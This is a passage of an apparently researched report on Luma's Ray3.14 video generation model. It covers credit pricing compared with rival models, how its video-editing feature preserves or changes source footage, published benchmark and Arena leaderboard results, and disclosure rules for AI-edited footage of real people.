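By November 2026, Luma's basic rate for both Ray3.14 and Ray3.2 was 100 credits for five seconds of video at 720p and 400 credits at 1080p. In the app, Ray3.2 costs 30 credits more if the user supplies no keyframes, so a five-second 720p clip made only from text costs 130 credits. Luma's price guide for developers doesn't list this surcharge.

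The guide also labels Ray3.2's 360p setting "draft" and lists it at 20 credits, the same as Draft Mode in Ray3.14, so Ray3.14's drafts are probably 360p too.

Luma has changed several of Ray3.14's prices since launch:

| Ray3.14 option | Credits at launch | Credits in November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, 720p | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| 10 seconds, 1080p | 800 | 1,200 | +50% |
| 5 seconds, 1080p HDR | 1,600 | 800 | −50% |
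| 5 seconds, 1080p HDR with EXR | 2,800 | 1,200 | −57% |
| 5 seconds of editing, 540p | 120 | 240 | +100% |
| 5 seconds of editing, 720p | 240 | 360 | +50% |
| 5 seconds of editing, 1080p | 960 | 720 | −25% |

A ten-second clip now costs three times as much as a five-second one. This may be because attention takes disproportionately more computation in longer clips. Users can instead generate five seconds and extend the clip by another five, which costs 200 credits at 720p rather than 300, but the second half may not continue the first as smoothly.

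### Rivals' prices

A fair comparison with other models has to match the resolution and account for sound, which Ray3.14 doesn't generate. Luma's app makes this easier because it charges for several rival models in the same credits. The Plus plan costs $30 a month for 10,000 credits, or 0.3 cents per credit. Luma AI's dollar prices for SDR video through the Ray3.2 API work out to the same rate. The table gives the cost of one minute of footage, not counting discarded clips.

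| Model | Sound | 720p | 1080p | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray3.14, 5-second clips | no | $3.60 | $14.40 | Luma |
| Ray3.14, 10-second clips | no | $5.40 | $21.60 | Luma |
| Kling 3.0 | no | $5.40 | $7.20 | Luma |
| Kling 4.0 | yes | $9.54 | $14.22 | Luma |
| MiniMax H3 Max | yes | $5.04 (768p) | $10.08 | Luma |
| Seedance 2.5 | yes | $14.04 | $34.38 | Luma |
| Veo 3.1 | yes | $25.20 | $25.20 | Luma |
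| Veo 3.1 Fast | yes | $6.00 | $7.20 | Google |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | yes | $3.00 | $4.80 | Google |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | yes | $4.20 | $6.00 | Runway |

The Luma prices are from November 2026, and Google's are from August. The last row uses the November rates in Runway's *API Pricing & Costs*, which also covers other companies' models.

At 720p, five-second clips from Ray3.14 are among the cheapest, although Veo 3.1 Lite costs less and includes sound. At 1080p, Ray3.14 costs twice as much as Kling 3.0 without sound and three times as much as Veo 3.1 Lite with sound. Seedance 2.5 and the standard Veo 3.1 cost more than Ray3.14.

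Some of these rivals may be upscaling lower-resolution video to 1080p. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* reports that Google describes that model's 1080p output as "with upsampling". Kling 3.0 costs only a third more at 1080p than at 720p, and Veo 3.1 costs the same at both, which could mean upscaling or simply a flat price. A customer who accepts upscaling can generate 720p clips with Ray3.14 and upscale them with Luma's upscaler for a total of $5.40 a minute, less than Kling 3.0 costs at 1080p.

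The cost of adding missing sound varies widely. Sound effects from ElevenLabs cost 25 credits a minute in Luma's app, or less than eight cents. Matching a speaker's lips to a recording costs 4 to 45 credits a second, or $0.72 to $8.10 a minute. The highest rate is more than twice the price of the 720p video.

Prices like these go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Kling 3.0 at $20.16 a minute for 1080p video with sound, bought directly from its developer. By November, Runway was selling Kling 3.0 Pro with sound for $10.20 a minute. That month, Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash at a price 30% lower than before, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Later in November, the Chinese company Sand.ai launched MAGI-2 at 0.5 yuan per second for 1080p, or roughly $4 a minute. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的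 MAGI-2* (2026) puts this at about a tenth of Seedance 2.5's price, but notes that failed attempts add to the real cost.

### Price and cost

Luma hasn't published what a clip costs it to make, so the processor costs in this example are invented. Suppose a five-second 720p clip from Ray3 took 60 cents' worth of processor time and sold for $1.07, leaving Luma 47 cents. If Ray3.14 needs a quarter of the processor time, its clip costs 15 cents to make and sells for 33 cents. Luma then earns 18 cents, which is less per clip but a larger share of the price. If Luma had instead made the model faster by using four times as many processors on each clip, the clip would still cost 60 cents to make, and Luma would lose 27 cents on each sale.

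The first case is more likely, but a company can sell below cost for a while to attract customers, and Luma had recently announced a large funding round.

Other companies' prices also change for reasons besides computing costs. Google cut the price of Veo 3 from $0.75 to $0.40 per second without replacing the model, as Neowin reported in *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. ByteDance raised some prices and lowered others within a few months. According to 程 (2026), in *涨价与降价并存*, it repeatedly raised prices in its consumer app Jimeng, where demand for Seedance 2.0 had created queues of eight hours or more. In June it offered developers a smaller version of the model at half the price of the standard one.

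Luma's later price changes for Ray3.14 are just as hard to explain by cost alone. The company doubled the price of editing at 540p and cut it by a quarter at 1080p, but a general change in computing costs should have moved both prices in the same direction.

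## Editing existing footage and keeping it consistent

Modify Video edits footage the user already has. A director can film an actor once, then have the model change the clothes, the lighting or the whole location while keeping the performance. Luma AI's *Introducing Modify Video* (2025) presented the first version in June 2025. That version ran on Ray2 and accepted clips of up to 10 seconds.

Suppose a film-maker uses a phone to record an actor in jeans and a hoodie walking across a car park, turning to the camera and speaking one line. The finished shot should show a knight in armour and a red cloak crossing a castle courtyard.

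### From phone footage to a new scene

The system first encodes the phone clip as a latent representation. Roebuck's *How Do I Use Modify Video to Transform Footage While Preserving Motion?* explains that Luma processes all input as 8-bit colour and crops clips that don't match one of its preset aspect ratios.

Other networks then extract control signals, simplified versions of the video that keep only what should survive the edit. Three common ones are pose (the positions of the actor's joints), depth (the distance of each point from the camera) and edges (the outlines in each frame). Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VEFX-Bench*, used all three to change how people move in existing clips. Each signal keeps something different:

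| Signal | What it keeps in the car park shot | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | The walk and the turn | Nothing holds the face or the background |
| Depth | The ground, the walls and the actor's place among them | Parked cars come back as carts or hay bales |
| Edges | Outlines of the face, hands and clothes | The hood shows through the armour |

A control network, or ControlNet, passes these signals to the denoiser. In the usual design, it is a trainable copy of part of the denoiser that reads the signal and adds its output to the denoiser's intermediate results:

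h′ = h + k × c

Here h is the denoiser's intermediate result, c is the control network's output and k is the strength of the control. At k = 0 the control signal has no effect, and a higher k keeps the output closer to the source. The connection starts at zero in training, so the new control network can't disrupt what the denoiser has already learned.

Some systems give the denoiser the source video itself. *Goku* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) joins the latents of the source clip and the unfinished new clip end to end, so that attention can compare every patch of one with every patch of the other. This quadruples the computation needed for attention. At launch, Luma charged 2.4 times as much for editing with Ray3.14 as for generating, which would fit either design.

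The prompt and a reference frame supply the new content. Roebuck recommends restyling the first frame with an image model and then generating the video from it. Liang and colleagues used a similar method to produce training examples. An image model restyled the first frame, depth maps kept the geometry constant, and a video editor applied the style to the rest of the clip. They note that restyling a whole video directly often makes it flicker and its style drift.

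The restyled frame has to match the control signals. Runware's Ray3.2 guide, *editing video*, warns that a transition is clean only if the frame keeps the source's composition. If the image model moves a knight two steps to the left, his position in the first frame won't match the pose signal.

Luma has confirmed most of these parts only for the models before and after Ray3.14. In June 2025, it listed pose, facial expression and scene structure as signals for the Ray2 version. In its July 2026 engineering post, it mentioned ControlNets and "custom networks" for the control signals in Ray3.2.

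The closest evidence for Ray3.14 is Roebuck's guide, which covers it together with Ray2 and Ray3. Roebuck writes that the system blurs edges and shapes at high strength settings to allow more change, so it probably uses some kind of outline signal. Luma hasn't disclosed which signals Ray3.14 uses or whether its denoiser also receives the source latent.

### Keeping the source or changing it

A signal that preserves an actor's performance can also preserve their original clothing, such as a hoodie. Luma's strength slider has three ranges: Adhere stays close to the original shapes, Flex allows larger changes of style, and Reimagine allows changes as large as turning a person into a creature.

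Adhere suits the new background, but armour has broad shoulder plates that don't fit the outline of a hoodie, so the result may be a hoodie with a metal texture. With Reimagine, the armour can take its proper shape, but the model may lose the camera movement. Roebuck warns that at the highest settings the model sometimes infers camera movement from the actor's pose, which creates zooms that weren't in the footage.

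A single slider can't solve this, because the model needs to be free to change the clothes while keeping the face the same. Roebuck suggests describing in the prompt what should stay the same, which depends on the model following the prompt.

Ray3.2 later separated the controls. Luma AI's *Ray3.2 Introduction & Core Concepts* (2026) describes separate scales from 1 to 9 for Motion and Structure, and independent locks for faces, bodies and poses. For the knight, the film-maker could lock the face, leave the body unlocked and lower Structure. Luma advises switching off the face lock when replacing the actor with a robot, because the lock can bring the actor's face back into the result.

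### Flicker, drift and lost identity

Even if the first frame of the knight is perfect, the next 400 may not match it. Flicker is a rapid change between neighbouring frames. It can start in the control signals. For example, an edge detector might find a crease in the hoodie in one frame and miss it in the next, so a line on the armour appears and disappears.

Drift is a slower loss of consistency. *Reference Forcing* (2026) gives the example of a red jacket that gradually turns orange. Many systems generate long videos in pieces, using the end of one piece to start the next. *TokenTrim* (2026) attributes such errors to a mismatch between training, where the model continues real footage, and use, where it continues its own slightly flawed output. The errors can then grow linearly or exponentially.

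A simple formula shows the difference:

new error = g × old error + b

Suppose the colour shifts by b = 2 degrees at each join, on a colour wheel where red is at 0 and orange at 30. The model carries old errors forward unchanged if g = 1 and exaggerates them if g = 1.5. The values of b and g are invented, as is the assumed five-second length of each piece.

| Clip length | Joins | Shift if g = 1 | Shift if g = 1.5 |
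|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 2° | 2° |
| 18 seconds | 3 | 6° | 9.5° |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 10° | 26° |

At 30 seconds, the exaggerating model has turned the knight's cloak almost orange.

Loss of identity has a related cause. If each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, a face 40 pixels wide takes up only about six tokens, so very little of the latent determines who the person is. If the knight turns away and back, the model has to recover the face from earlier frames. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) found that a model given only the previous piece of video lacks the long-term information to keep such attributes stable.

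Editing should drift less than generation from text, because the source footage supplies the pose and layout for every frame. The actor's position is as well defined at second 17 as at second 1. But the red cloak isn't in the phone footage, so nothing in the source can correct its colour. Drift should therefore mostly affect whatever the user changed.

A model can avoid joins between segments by processing the whole clip at once, but full attention then needs about 13 times as many comparisons for an 18-second clip as for a 5-second one. Luma hasn't said whether Ray3.14 splits long clips into segments.

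### Why animation shows the errors

Luma promotes Ray3.14 especially for animation. According to Barona, its style is more consistent in "2D / cartoon / anime", but neither the FAQ nor the announcement explains why these styles are difficult.

Flat colour is probably part of the reason. In live footage, grain and texture vary the pixel values, so a small colour error is hard to see. A cartoon character's coat may be a single colour across 50,000 pixels. If that colour shifts by a few levels between frames, the whole coat pulses. Outlines cause a similar problem, because it is easy to see a black line widen from three pixels to four against a plain background.

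A hand-drawn style also depends on timing. Animators often hold each drawing for two frames, which gives 12 drawings a second in video that runs at 24 frames a second. A video model trained mostly on live-action footage may add movement between the drawings or let a held drawing wobble. The animation then no longer looks hand-drawn, even if every frame looks right.

### What Ray3.14 improved and what it lacked

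Ray3 Modify, released in December 2025, added character references and introduced start and end frames for editing. Luma AI claimed that its new "high-signal" design followed the actor's timing, eye line and movement more closely. With a character reference, the film-maker could take the knight's face and costume from one picture and apply them to the actor's performance.

Luma AI claimed that Ray3.14 would keep subjects, objects and style more consistent from frame to frame in Modify Video. Post Magazine's *Luma AI's Ray3.14 reduces generative video tradeoffs* (2026) repeated the company's statement that other models can struggle with "flicker, drift and inconsistency". Luma published no measurements of these problems.

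The 18-second limit is also not entirely clear. Roebuck's guide, updated three weeks after the launch, still gives 10 seconds as the maximum upload. Luma's later Ray3.2 guide contrasts that model with one whose output was trimmed or looped to a fixed 5 or 10 seconds, apparently Ray3.14. Users may have been able to edit 18 seconds of footage only in some settings.

In Ray3 Modify, the user-supplied "end frame" applies at five seconds, even if the clip is longer. If Ray3.14 kept that rule, an 18-second edit had no such frame to correct it in the last 13 seconds.

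Ray3.14's missing features would cause problems in the knight's scene. The model edits each shot separately, so without a character reference the knight may have different armour in the close-up. Giving the model a restyled first frame for every shot helps, but the film-maker has to make those frames match. Modify Video in Ray3.14 lacks HDR and EXR, so the edited shots won't match the rest of an HDR film. The model also lacks Reframe, so the film-maker needs another model to make a vertical version.

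Adobe, however, tells Firefly users they can upload reference images when editing with Ray3.14. Adobe may have added this option itself, or "reference" may mean something broader than Luma's character feature.

### What Ray3.2 added

Luma filled most of these gaps in June 2026 with Ray3.2, which has Reframe and can edit in HDR and EXR. Its output is exactly as long as the source video. According to Luma AI's *Direct any frame. Finish every cut*, it also keeps the original sound and transfers the expressions of up to eight faces.

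The larger change is the number of keyframes. With 16 spread evenly over a 20-second clip, no frame is more than 0.7 seconds from an anchor, so the red cloak has little time to drift. (Luma's product page gives the limit as 16, while its guide gives 64.)

The maximum length is 20 seconds at 24 frames per second, 15 at 30 and 7 at 60. These work out to 480, 450 and 420 frames, so the limit seems to come from the number of frames the system can process.

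Ray3.2 still has trouble with heavy camera shake, fast action, dark or blurry footage, overlapping people and hidden faces. Phone footage often has several of these problems. Luma's engineering post mentions an iPhone scene as possible input, but the product page recommends a steady camera, good light and a single clear subject.

### Tests of video editing models

Two of the 2026 benchmarks included a Luma model. For *VEFX-Bench*, Gao and colleagues tested ten systems on 300 pairs of videos and editing instructions. They scored each result from 1 to 4 on three questions: whether the system made the requested change, how good the video looked, and whether everything else stayed the same.

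The scores come from an automated judge that the researchers trained on human ratings. Its ranking of two edits of the same clip matched the human ranking in 87% of pairs, counting human ties as matches.

A plain average of the three scores would be misleading. A system that returns the source video untouched gets 1 for the instruction and 4 for each of the others, an average of 3.0. Gao and colleagues therefore rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and combine them as

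overall = 1 + 3 × (i² × r × e)^¼

where i is the score for following the instruction, r for visual quality and e for leaving the rest alone. The untouched video now scores 1, the minimum.

| System | Overall | Instruction | Visual quality | Rest unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling o3 omni | 3.06 | 3.03 | 3.59 | 3.04 |
| Kling o1 | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 2.91 | 2.82 | 3.32 | 2.92 |
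| Seedance 2.0 | 2.77 | 2.81 | 3.42 | 3.09 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.72 | 2.61 | 3.35 | 3.38 |
| Luma Ray3 | 2.72 | 2.70 | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| UniVideo | 2.52 | 2.29 | 3.27 | 3.09 |
| Wan 2.6 | 2.15 | 2.01 | 3.32 | 2.45 |
| Luma Ray2 | 1.80 | 2.04 | 2.53 | 1.36 |
| VACE | 1.78 | 2.03 | 3.17 | 1.18 |

Ray3 came sixth. Its videos looked about as good as those of the systems just above it, but it made more changes that the user hadn't asked for. In the last column, a 3 means one clear unwanted change, and a 2 means two or three, or a large one in the background. Ray3 was still far better than Ray2, which often changed the whole scene.

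Liang and colleagues tested Ray3 on 1,000 clips of 3 to 10 seconds, alongside Runway Gen-4, seven open models and their own system. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score how well each followed the instructions. Runway scored 0.758, Ray3 0.741 and the researchers' model 0.627. Runway was slightly ahead of Ray3 on every measure, including temporal consistency (0.947 to 0.940).

Luma had reported the opposite result in June 2025, when outside raters in a blind test preferred its Ray2 version of Modify Video to Runway's tool. Luma published no scores, and both companies have since replaced those models.

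A high consistency score doesn't mean a model made the requested edit. InsV2V, an older open model, scored 0.951 for consistency, higher than both commercial systems, but only 0.391 for following instructions.

Both papers call the Luma model Ray3, and Gao and colleagues cite its September 2025 launch, so the results can't confirm that Ray3.14 made editing more consistent. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) may discourage tests of Ray3.14 by forbidding customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about the company's services.

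Other benchmarks don't include Luma but show how hard the knight shot is. *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 626 instructions, each calling for about three changes to a clip. It uses 9,990 checklist questions to test whether ten models made the changes, made them look real and preserved the rest of the clip.

Wan2.7, the best model at following instructions, got 82% of those questions right, but only 57% when the change also had to look realistic. The best open model, OmniWeaving, reached 30% on this stricter measure. If three changes each had an independent 82% chance of success, all three would succeed in 55% of clips.

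The researchers also found a trade-off between making the edit and preserving the rest of the footage. HappyHorse 1.0 followed fewer instructions than Wan2.7 (77%) but preserved more of the source, scoring 92.7 against 87.9. Ditto, an open model, scored 58.0 for preservation and got 49% of the instruction questions right.

Replacing a background is difficult even as a single task. *Kiwi-Edit* (2026) reports background-change scores of 2.67 for the open Kiwi-Edit model and 2.62 for Runway's commercial Aleph on OpenVE-Bench, a set of 431 clips. A model grades the results from 1 to 5, according to *VINCIE-NExT* (2026).

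### Marking the result and using real people

The finished shot shows a real actor in a place the actor never visited. Under Luma's terms of May 2026, anyone who uses output that identifies or resembles a person must publicly disclose that it is AI-generated. Users may not create deepfakes, impersonate people or pass off output as made by humans. They must also guarantee that they hold the rights and consents for everything they upload, so the film-maker is responsible for getting the actor's permission.

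Luma's shorter *Content Moderation Policy* (2026) bans sexual, harmful, hateful, illegal and infringing content but has no separate rule about real people.

Luma reserves the right to add watermarks or content credentials to output but doesn't promise to add them to every clip. Users may not remove them. Content credentials are signed records, attached to a file, of how it was made or edited. C2PA maintains the standard for them, and its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how they can also mark which parts of a picture AI has changed. For Modify Video, an accurate record would probably have to mark the whole frame, because the tool transforms the entire video.

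Adobe announced in *Generative AI content transparency* that from August 2026 its applications, including Firefly, would automatically attach these credentials to content that AI has generated or edited. The rule covers supported models from other companies, and customers can't switch it off. A Ray3.14 edit made in Firefly should now carry a record of AI editing, while the same edit made in Luma's app may not. Adobe doesn't control whether other platforms display that record.

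## How Ray3 and Ray3.14 compare with other models

Most published comparisons of Luma's video models with their rivals tested Ray3, not Ray3.14. The most favourable comes from Luma itself.

### Luma's evaluation of Ray3

On 14 October 2025, less than a month after launching Ray3, Luma published an evaluation by two of its engineers, Day and Motwani. They describe two kinds of testing. Trained raters at Luma scored thousands of clips from each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), generated from prompts of varying style and difficulty. An outside evaluator compared Ray3 with Google's Veo 3, Runway Gen-4, Midjourney Video and Moonvalley's Marey.

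| Quality | What raters looked for | Ray3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and motion | Bodies with weight, cloth and light that behave naturally | Ahead of all four |
| Following instructions | Events, details and mood that match the prompt | Level with Veo 3, ahead of the rest |
| Motion artefacts | Distorted limbs, jittering textures, unnatural blur | Ahead of all four |
| Visual quality | Composition, light, colour and fine detail | Ahead of all four |
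| Temporal consistency | People and objects that keep their form | Ahead of all four |
| Fidelity to a reference image | The same face, layout and colours as the image | Close to the best |
| Overall | | Level with Veo 3, ahead of the rest |

The instruction-following prompts could be demanding. One sample describes a blue-skinned alien in a 1950s diner uniform walking out of a door, then a mariachi guitarist appearing from behind the house, then a group of penguins entering.

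Ray3 came first for four qualities and was close to the best for the other two, but it only matched Veo 3 overall. Its leads may have been small, or the evaluator may have asked for an overall preference separately. The text doesn't include enough detail to tell, since the results are left to charts and no scores are given. Also missing are the evaluator's name, the number of clips and votes, whether raters heard Veo 3's sound, and whether Ray3 ran in its reasoning mode. The "thousands" of clips belong to Luma's internal testing. Day and Motwani call reasoning a key driver of Ray3's performance but report no test with it switched off.

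Luma's choice of rivals also helped Ray3. Luma left out Kuaishou's Kling, MiniMax's Hailuo and ByteDance's Seedance, all of which were strong by October 2025. It also left out OpenAI's Sora 2, though it may have finished testing before Sora 2 came out.

### An outside test of human movement

Two of the omitted companies beat Luma in *HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Stanford and Peking University. It tested 13 models, including Ray3, on how realistically people move in their videos. It covers 51 kinds of movement, such as ballet, badminton and parkour, each in a gentle and an intense version. To make the clips easy to measure, every prompt asks for one person, visible from head to foot, in a plain studio with a fixed camera.

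Software then checks each clip for six faults: extra limbs, bones that change length, joints that bend too far, body parts that pass through each other, impossible speeds and jerky movement. For most of these checks, it first reconstructs the person's skeleton or body surface in three dimensions. Five of the six scores use the formula

score = 100 × (1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence)

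where frequency is the share of frames with the fault, severity is how bad it is in those frames, from 0 to 1, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of bad frames as a share of the clip. Suppose a dancer has a third hand for one second of a five-second clip, with a severity of 0.5. Frequency and persistence are both 0.2, so the clip scores 100 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.15 − 0.04) = 71. The bone-length score instead measures how far each bone strays from its usual length.

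The table shows the overall score and three of its six parts for some of the models.

| Model | Overall | Extra limbs | Joint range | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 96.2 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro fast | 92.6 | 94.2 | 86.8 | 98.1 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 90.8 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 95.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 80.6 | 90.1 |
| Luma Ray3 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 98.6 |
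| Veo 3.1 fast | 86.8 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Sora 2 | 81.7 | 91.9 | 77.8 | 73.1 |

Ray3 came fourth, almost level with the open model HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its movement was the smoothest of all 13 models and matched real footage. But it came second to last for extra limbs, ahead of only Veo 3.1 fast. This is hard to reconcile with Luma's claim that Ray3 shows motion artefacts, including distorted limbs, far less often than any other model. Luma didn't compare Ray3 with most of the models in this test, though, and Ray3 beat Google's model here, as it had in Luma's evaluation.

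The researchers note that some models achieve high smoothness by making people move too little, while models that generate more dynamic action often lose smoothness or distort the body.

The researchers also asked two AI models to judge the same 13 video generators. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which watched the videos, ranked Ray3 third, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only still images, ranked it 11th. Ray3 could get such different rankings if its motion looks natural but its individual frames sometimes contain errors, such as an extra hand.

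Reconstructing a skeleton from ordinary video introduces errors, so even real clips from the internet don't score 100. The researchers warn against reading small gaps as a ranking, but no model moved more than one place when they changed the software and settings. They also collected about 1,200 judgements from AI and biomechanics researchers, and the resulting ranking closely matched the benchmark's.

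Day and Motwani wrote that most existing tests judge single frames and overlook faults of movement, which was one of Luma's arguments for designing its own evaluation. *HumanScore* supports this argument. Its speed and smoothness scores correlated only weakly (0.19 to 0.35) with three scores from the automated test VBench. A model can therefore do well on such tests and still generate people who move unnaturally.

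### How blind votes become a score

The best-known rankings of video models come from blind votes. On the websites Arena and Artificial Analysis, people compare two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. Each site turns its votes into Elo scores, named after a rating system for chess players. The scores predict how often one model will beat another:

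P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, the power of ten is 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56 = 64% of votes. A should win 76% with a 200-point lead and 50% if the scores are equal.

Chess federations update a player's rating after each game. Arena instead fits all its scores together using the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Rapidata explains on its own leaderboard of video models, gives each competitor a strength that determines its likelihood of winning. If A's strength is s_A and B's is s_B, then

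P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

With s = 10^(R/400), this is the same formula as before. The program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is 200 points ahead of C and should win 76% of votes between them. This assumes that one number can describe how good a model is, which may be wrong if, for example, A makes better landscapes and C makes better faces.

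Only differences between scores matter, so each site can choose where its scale starts. Artificial Analysis, for example, fixes ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro at exactly 1,000 on its boards for video with sound. A score of 1,200 there therefore can't be compared with the same score on Arena.

The sites also have different voters and prompts, so their rankings can differ. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, Grok Imagine 1.0 reached first place for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis in early 2026 but fourth on Arena.

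### Ray3's place on the leaderboards

Arena added Ray3 to its text-to-video and image-to-video leaderboards on 14 November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On 27 January 2026, the day after Luma released Ray3.14, Arena (2026) ranked Ray3 14th of 29 models for text-to-video. The table shows how Ray3's position changed. The last column uses the Elo formula to predict how often the leading model would beat Ray3.

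| Date in 2026 | Ray3's place | Ray3's score | Votes | Top score | Leader's share against Ray3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 14th of 29 | 1204 ± 23 | 1,057 | 1370 ± 14 | 72% |
| 6 March | 20th of 37 | 1204 ± 23 | 1,057 | 1381 ± 16 | 73% |
| 12 May | 22nd of 39 | 1207 ± 22 | 1,121 | 1457 ± 9 | 81% |
| Early September | 31st of 48 | 1205 ± 22 | 1,129 | 1515 ± 15 | 86% |

Ray3's score hardly changed. It fell 17 places because other companies released better models.

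Ray3 ranked between 12th and 20th in January, given the margin of error. It was grouped with Kling 2.5 Turbo, Kling 2.6 Pro and two Hailuo models, well behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, which tied for first place with 1370. Ray2 scored 1066, so voters should prefer Ray3 to Ray2 69% of the time. This is good independent evidence that Ray3 was a large improvement over Ray2.

Luma's claim of parity with Veo 3 is less well supported. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which reproduces Arena's scores from February 2026, lists Veo 3 without sound at 1256 ± 11 and Ray3 at 1204 ± 23. The 52-point gap is larger than the two margins combined. With that gap, Veo 3 would be expected to win 57% of silent comparisons, so Ray3 was close to Veo 3 but probably not level with it. Midjourney, Moonvalley and Runway had no models on Arena's text-to-video board in January. When Runway's newer Gen-4.5 joined in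 March, Arena scored it at 1214 ± 11, a statistical tie with Ray3.

On the same list, Veo 3 Fast scored 1350 with sound and 1251 without it. If the two versions otherwise produced similar clips, sound added 99 points, enough to win 64% of votes against the silent version. Ray3 makes only silent video and was 166 points behind the leaders in January, so the lack of sound may explain more than half of that gap.

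Votes on these boards also don't reflect some of what Luma sells. A voter watching a short clip in a browser can't tell whether an EXR file holds extra detail in the highlights, and the score doesn't account for price. Votes don't closely match accuracy of movement either. Sora 2 was one of Arena's highest-rated models in January but came 11th of 13 in *HumanScore*.

Luma has no model on Artificial Analysis's leaderboards for video with sound, where silent models can't compete. The site ranks silent video separately. In about June 2026, its top five silent text-to-video models were HappyHorse-1.0, Seedance 2.0, two versions of Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine. Luma was also missing from the top five for silent image-to-video later that summer.

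### The missing scores for Ray3.14

The Luma score on Arena can't be for Ray3.14. Ray3 had 1,057 votes the day after Ray3.14's release and the same number in March, while Seedance 1.5 pro went from about 12,000 votes to more than 31,000. Arena had evidently stopped putting Ray3 into new comparisons. The small changes since then probably come from reprocessing old votes, because Ray2's total fell by almost 400 between March and May. Voters have therefore probably never compared Ray3 with the models that now lead the board, and the 86% in the table is extrapolated from results against other models.

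Arena's log has no entry for Ray3.14 or Ray3.2 up to 26 October 2026. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's updates, lists no Luma model from 4 November to 3 December either.

Ray3.14 had no API at launch, which made it hard to include in large comparisons like Arena. When a visitor to Arena types a prompt, the site has to send it automatically to two models, which each generate a clip. Without an API, someone would have to enter each prompt in Luma's app and download the result. A researcher could do that for the 102 prompts in *HumanScore*, but not for the tens of thousands of comparisons a leading model gets on Arena.

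A company can get a model without a public API ranked by giving a leaderboard private access. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 shared first place on Artificial Analysis in about June 2026, when the site still marked it "No API available". Ray3 joined Arena in 2025, apparently without a public API for developers. Ray3.2 has had an API since June 2026 but hasn't joined Arena. Arena added two versions of Luma's image model, Uni-1.1, in May, so Luma does take part in other rankings. The lack of an API may explain why Ray3.14 was missing at first, but by the summer Luma or Arena had probably chosen not to enter Luma's video models.

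As a result, no public score shows whether Ray3.14 makes better video than Ray3. Luma published an evaluation of Ray3 within a month but doesn't seem to have published one for the update. Only Luma's own statements therefore support the improvements it announced in prompt-following and stability. The same is true of its promotion of Ray3.14 for animation, since none of the evaluations and leaderboards above gives Luma a separate score for animated clips.

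To match the leaders of January 2026, Ray3.14 would have had to score 166 Arena points higher than Ray3, a bigger gain than the 138 points between Ray2 and Ray3. It is unlikely to have gained that much, since it came out four months after Ray3, was promoted mainly on speed and price, and did not add sound. A smaller gain is plausible and would be easy to detect. If Ray3.14 were 50 points better than Ray3, it would win 57% of direct votes between the two, and about 400 votes would usually be enough to distinguish that from chance.

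### The leading models at the end of 2026

The top of Arena's leaderboard changed completely in the ten months after Ray3.14's release. Seedance 2.0 was in first place in May, but a Google model had overtaken it by early September. The next table gives Arena's text-to-video scores from early September, with Ray3 for comparison.

| Place | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 1515 ± 15 |
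| 2 | Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1511 ± 10 |
| 3 | Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1494 ± 19 |
| 4 | FLUX 3 | Black Forest Labs | 1494 ± 17 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1491 ± 19 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1482 ± 12 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1479 ± 8 |
| 8 | MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1462 ± 10 |
| 9 | Muse Video | Meta | 1456 ± 15 |
| 10 | HappyHorse-1.0 | Alibaba | 1427 ± 13 |
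| 31 | Ray3 | Luma AI | 1205 ± 22 |

The top five models are too close to rank with confidence. Sora 2 Pro, joint first in January, had dropped to 11th, though its score of 1367 had barely changed. Even the tenth model was 222 points ahead of Ray3 and would be expected to win 78% of votes against it.

Google replaced its leading model in November with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reported that the new model took first place on two of Arena's boards on 5 November. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ranked Seedance 2.0 sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth for the week ending 15 November. Arena added Kling 4.0 to the text-to-video board on 30 November.

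Other rankings have different leaders. Around August, Seedance 2.0 (1191 ± 7), MiniMax H3 (1184 ± 9) and Gemini Omni Flash (1182 ± 8) were nearly tied on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. For image-to-video without audio, Gemini Omni Flash led with 1365, ahead of MiniMax H3 with 1346.

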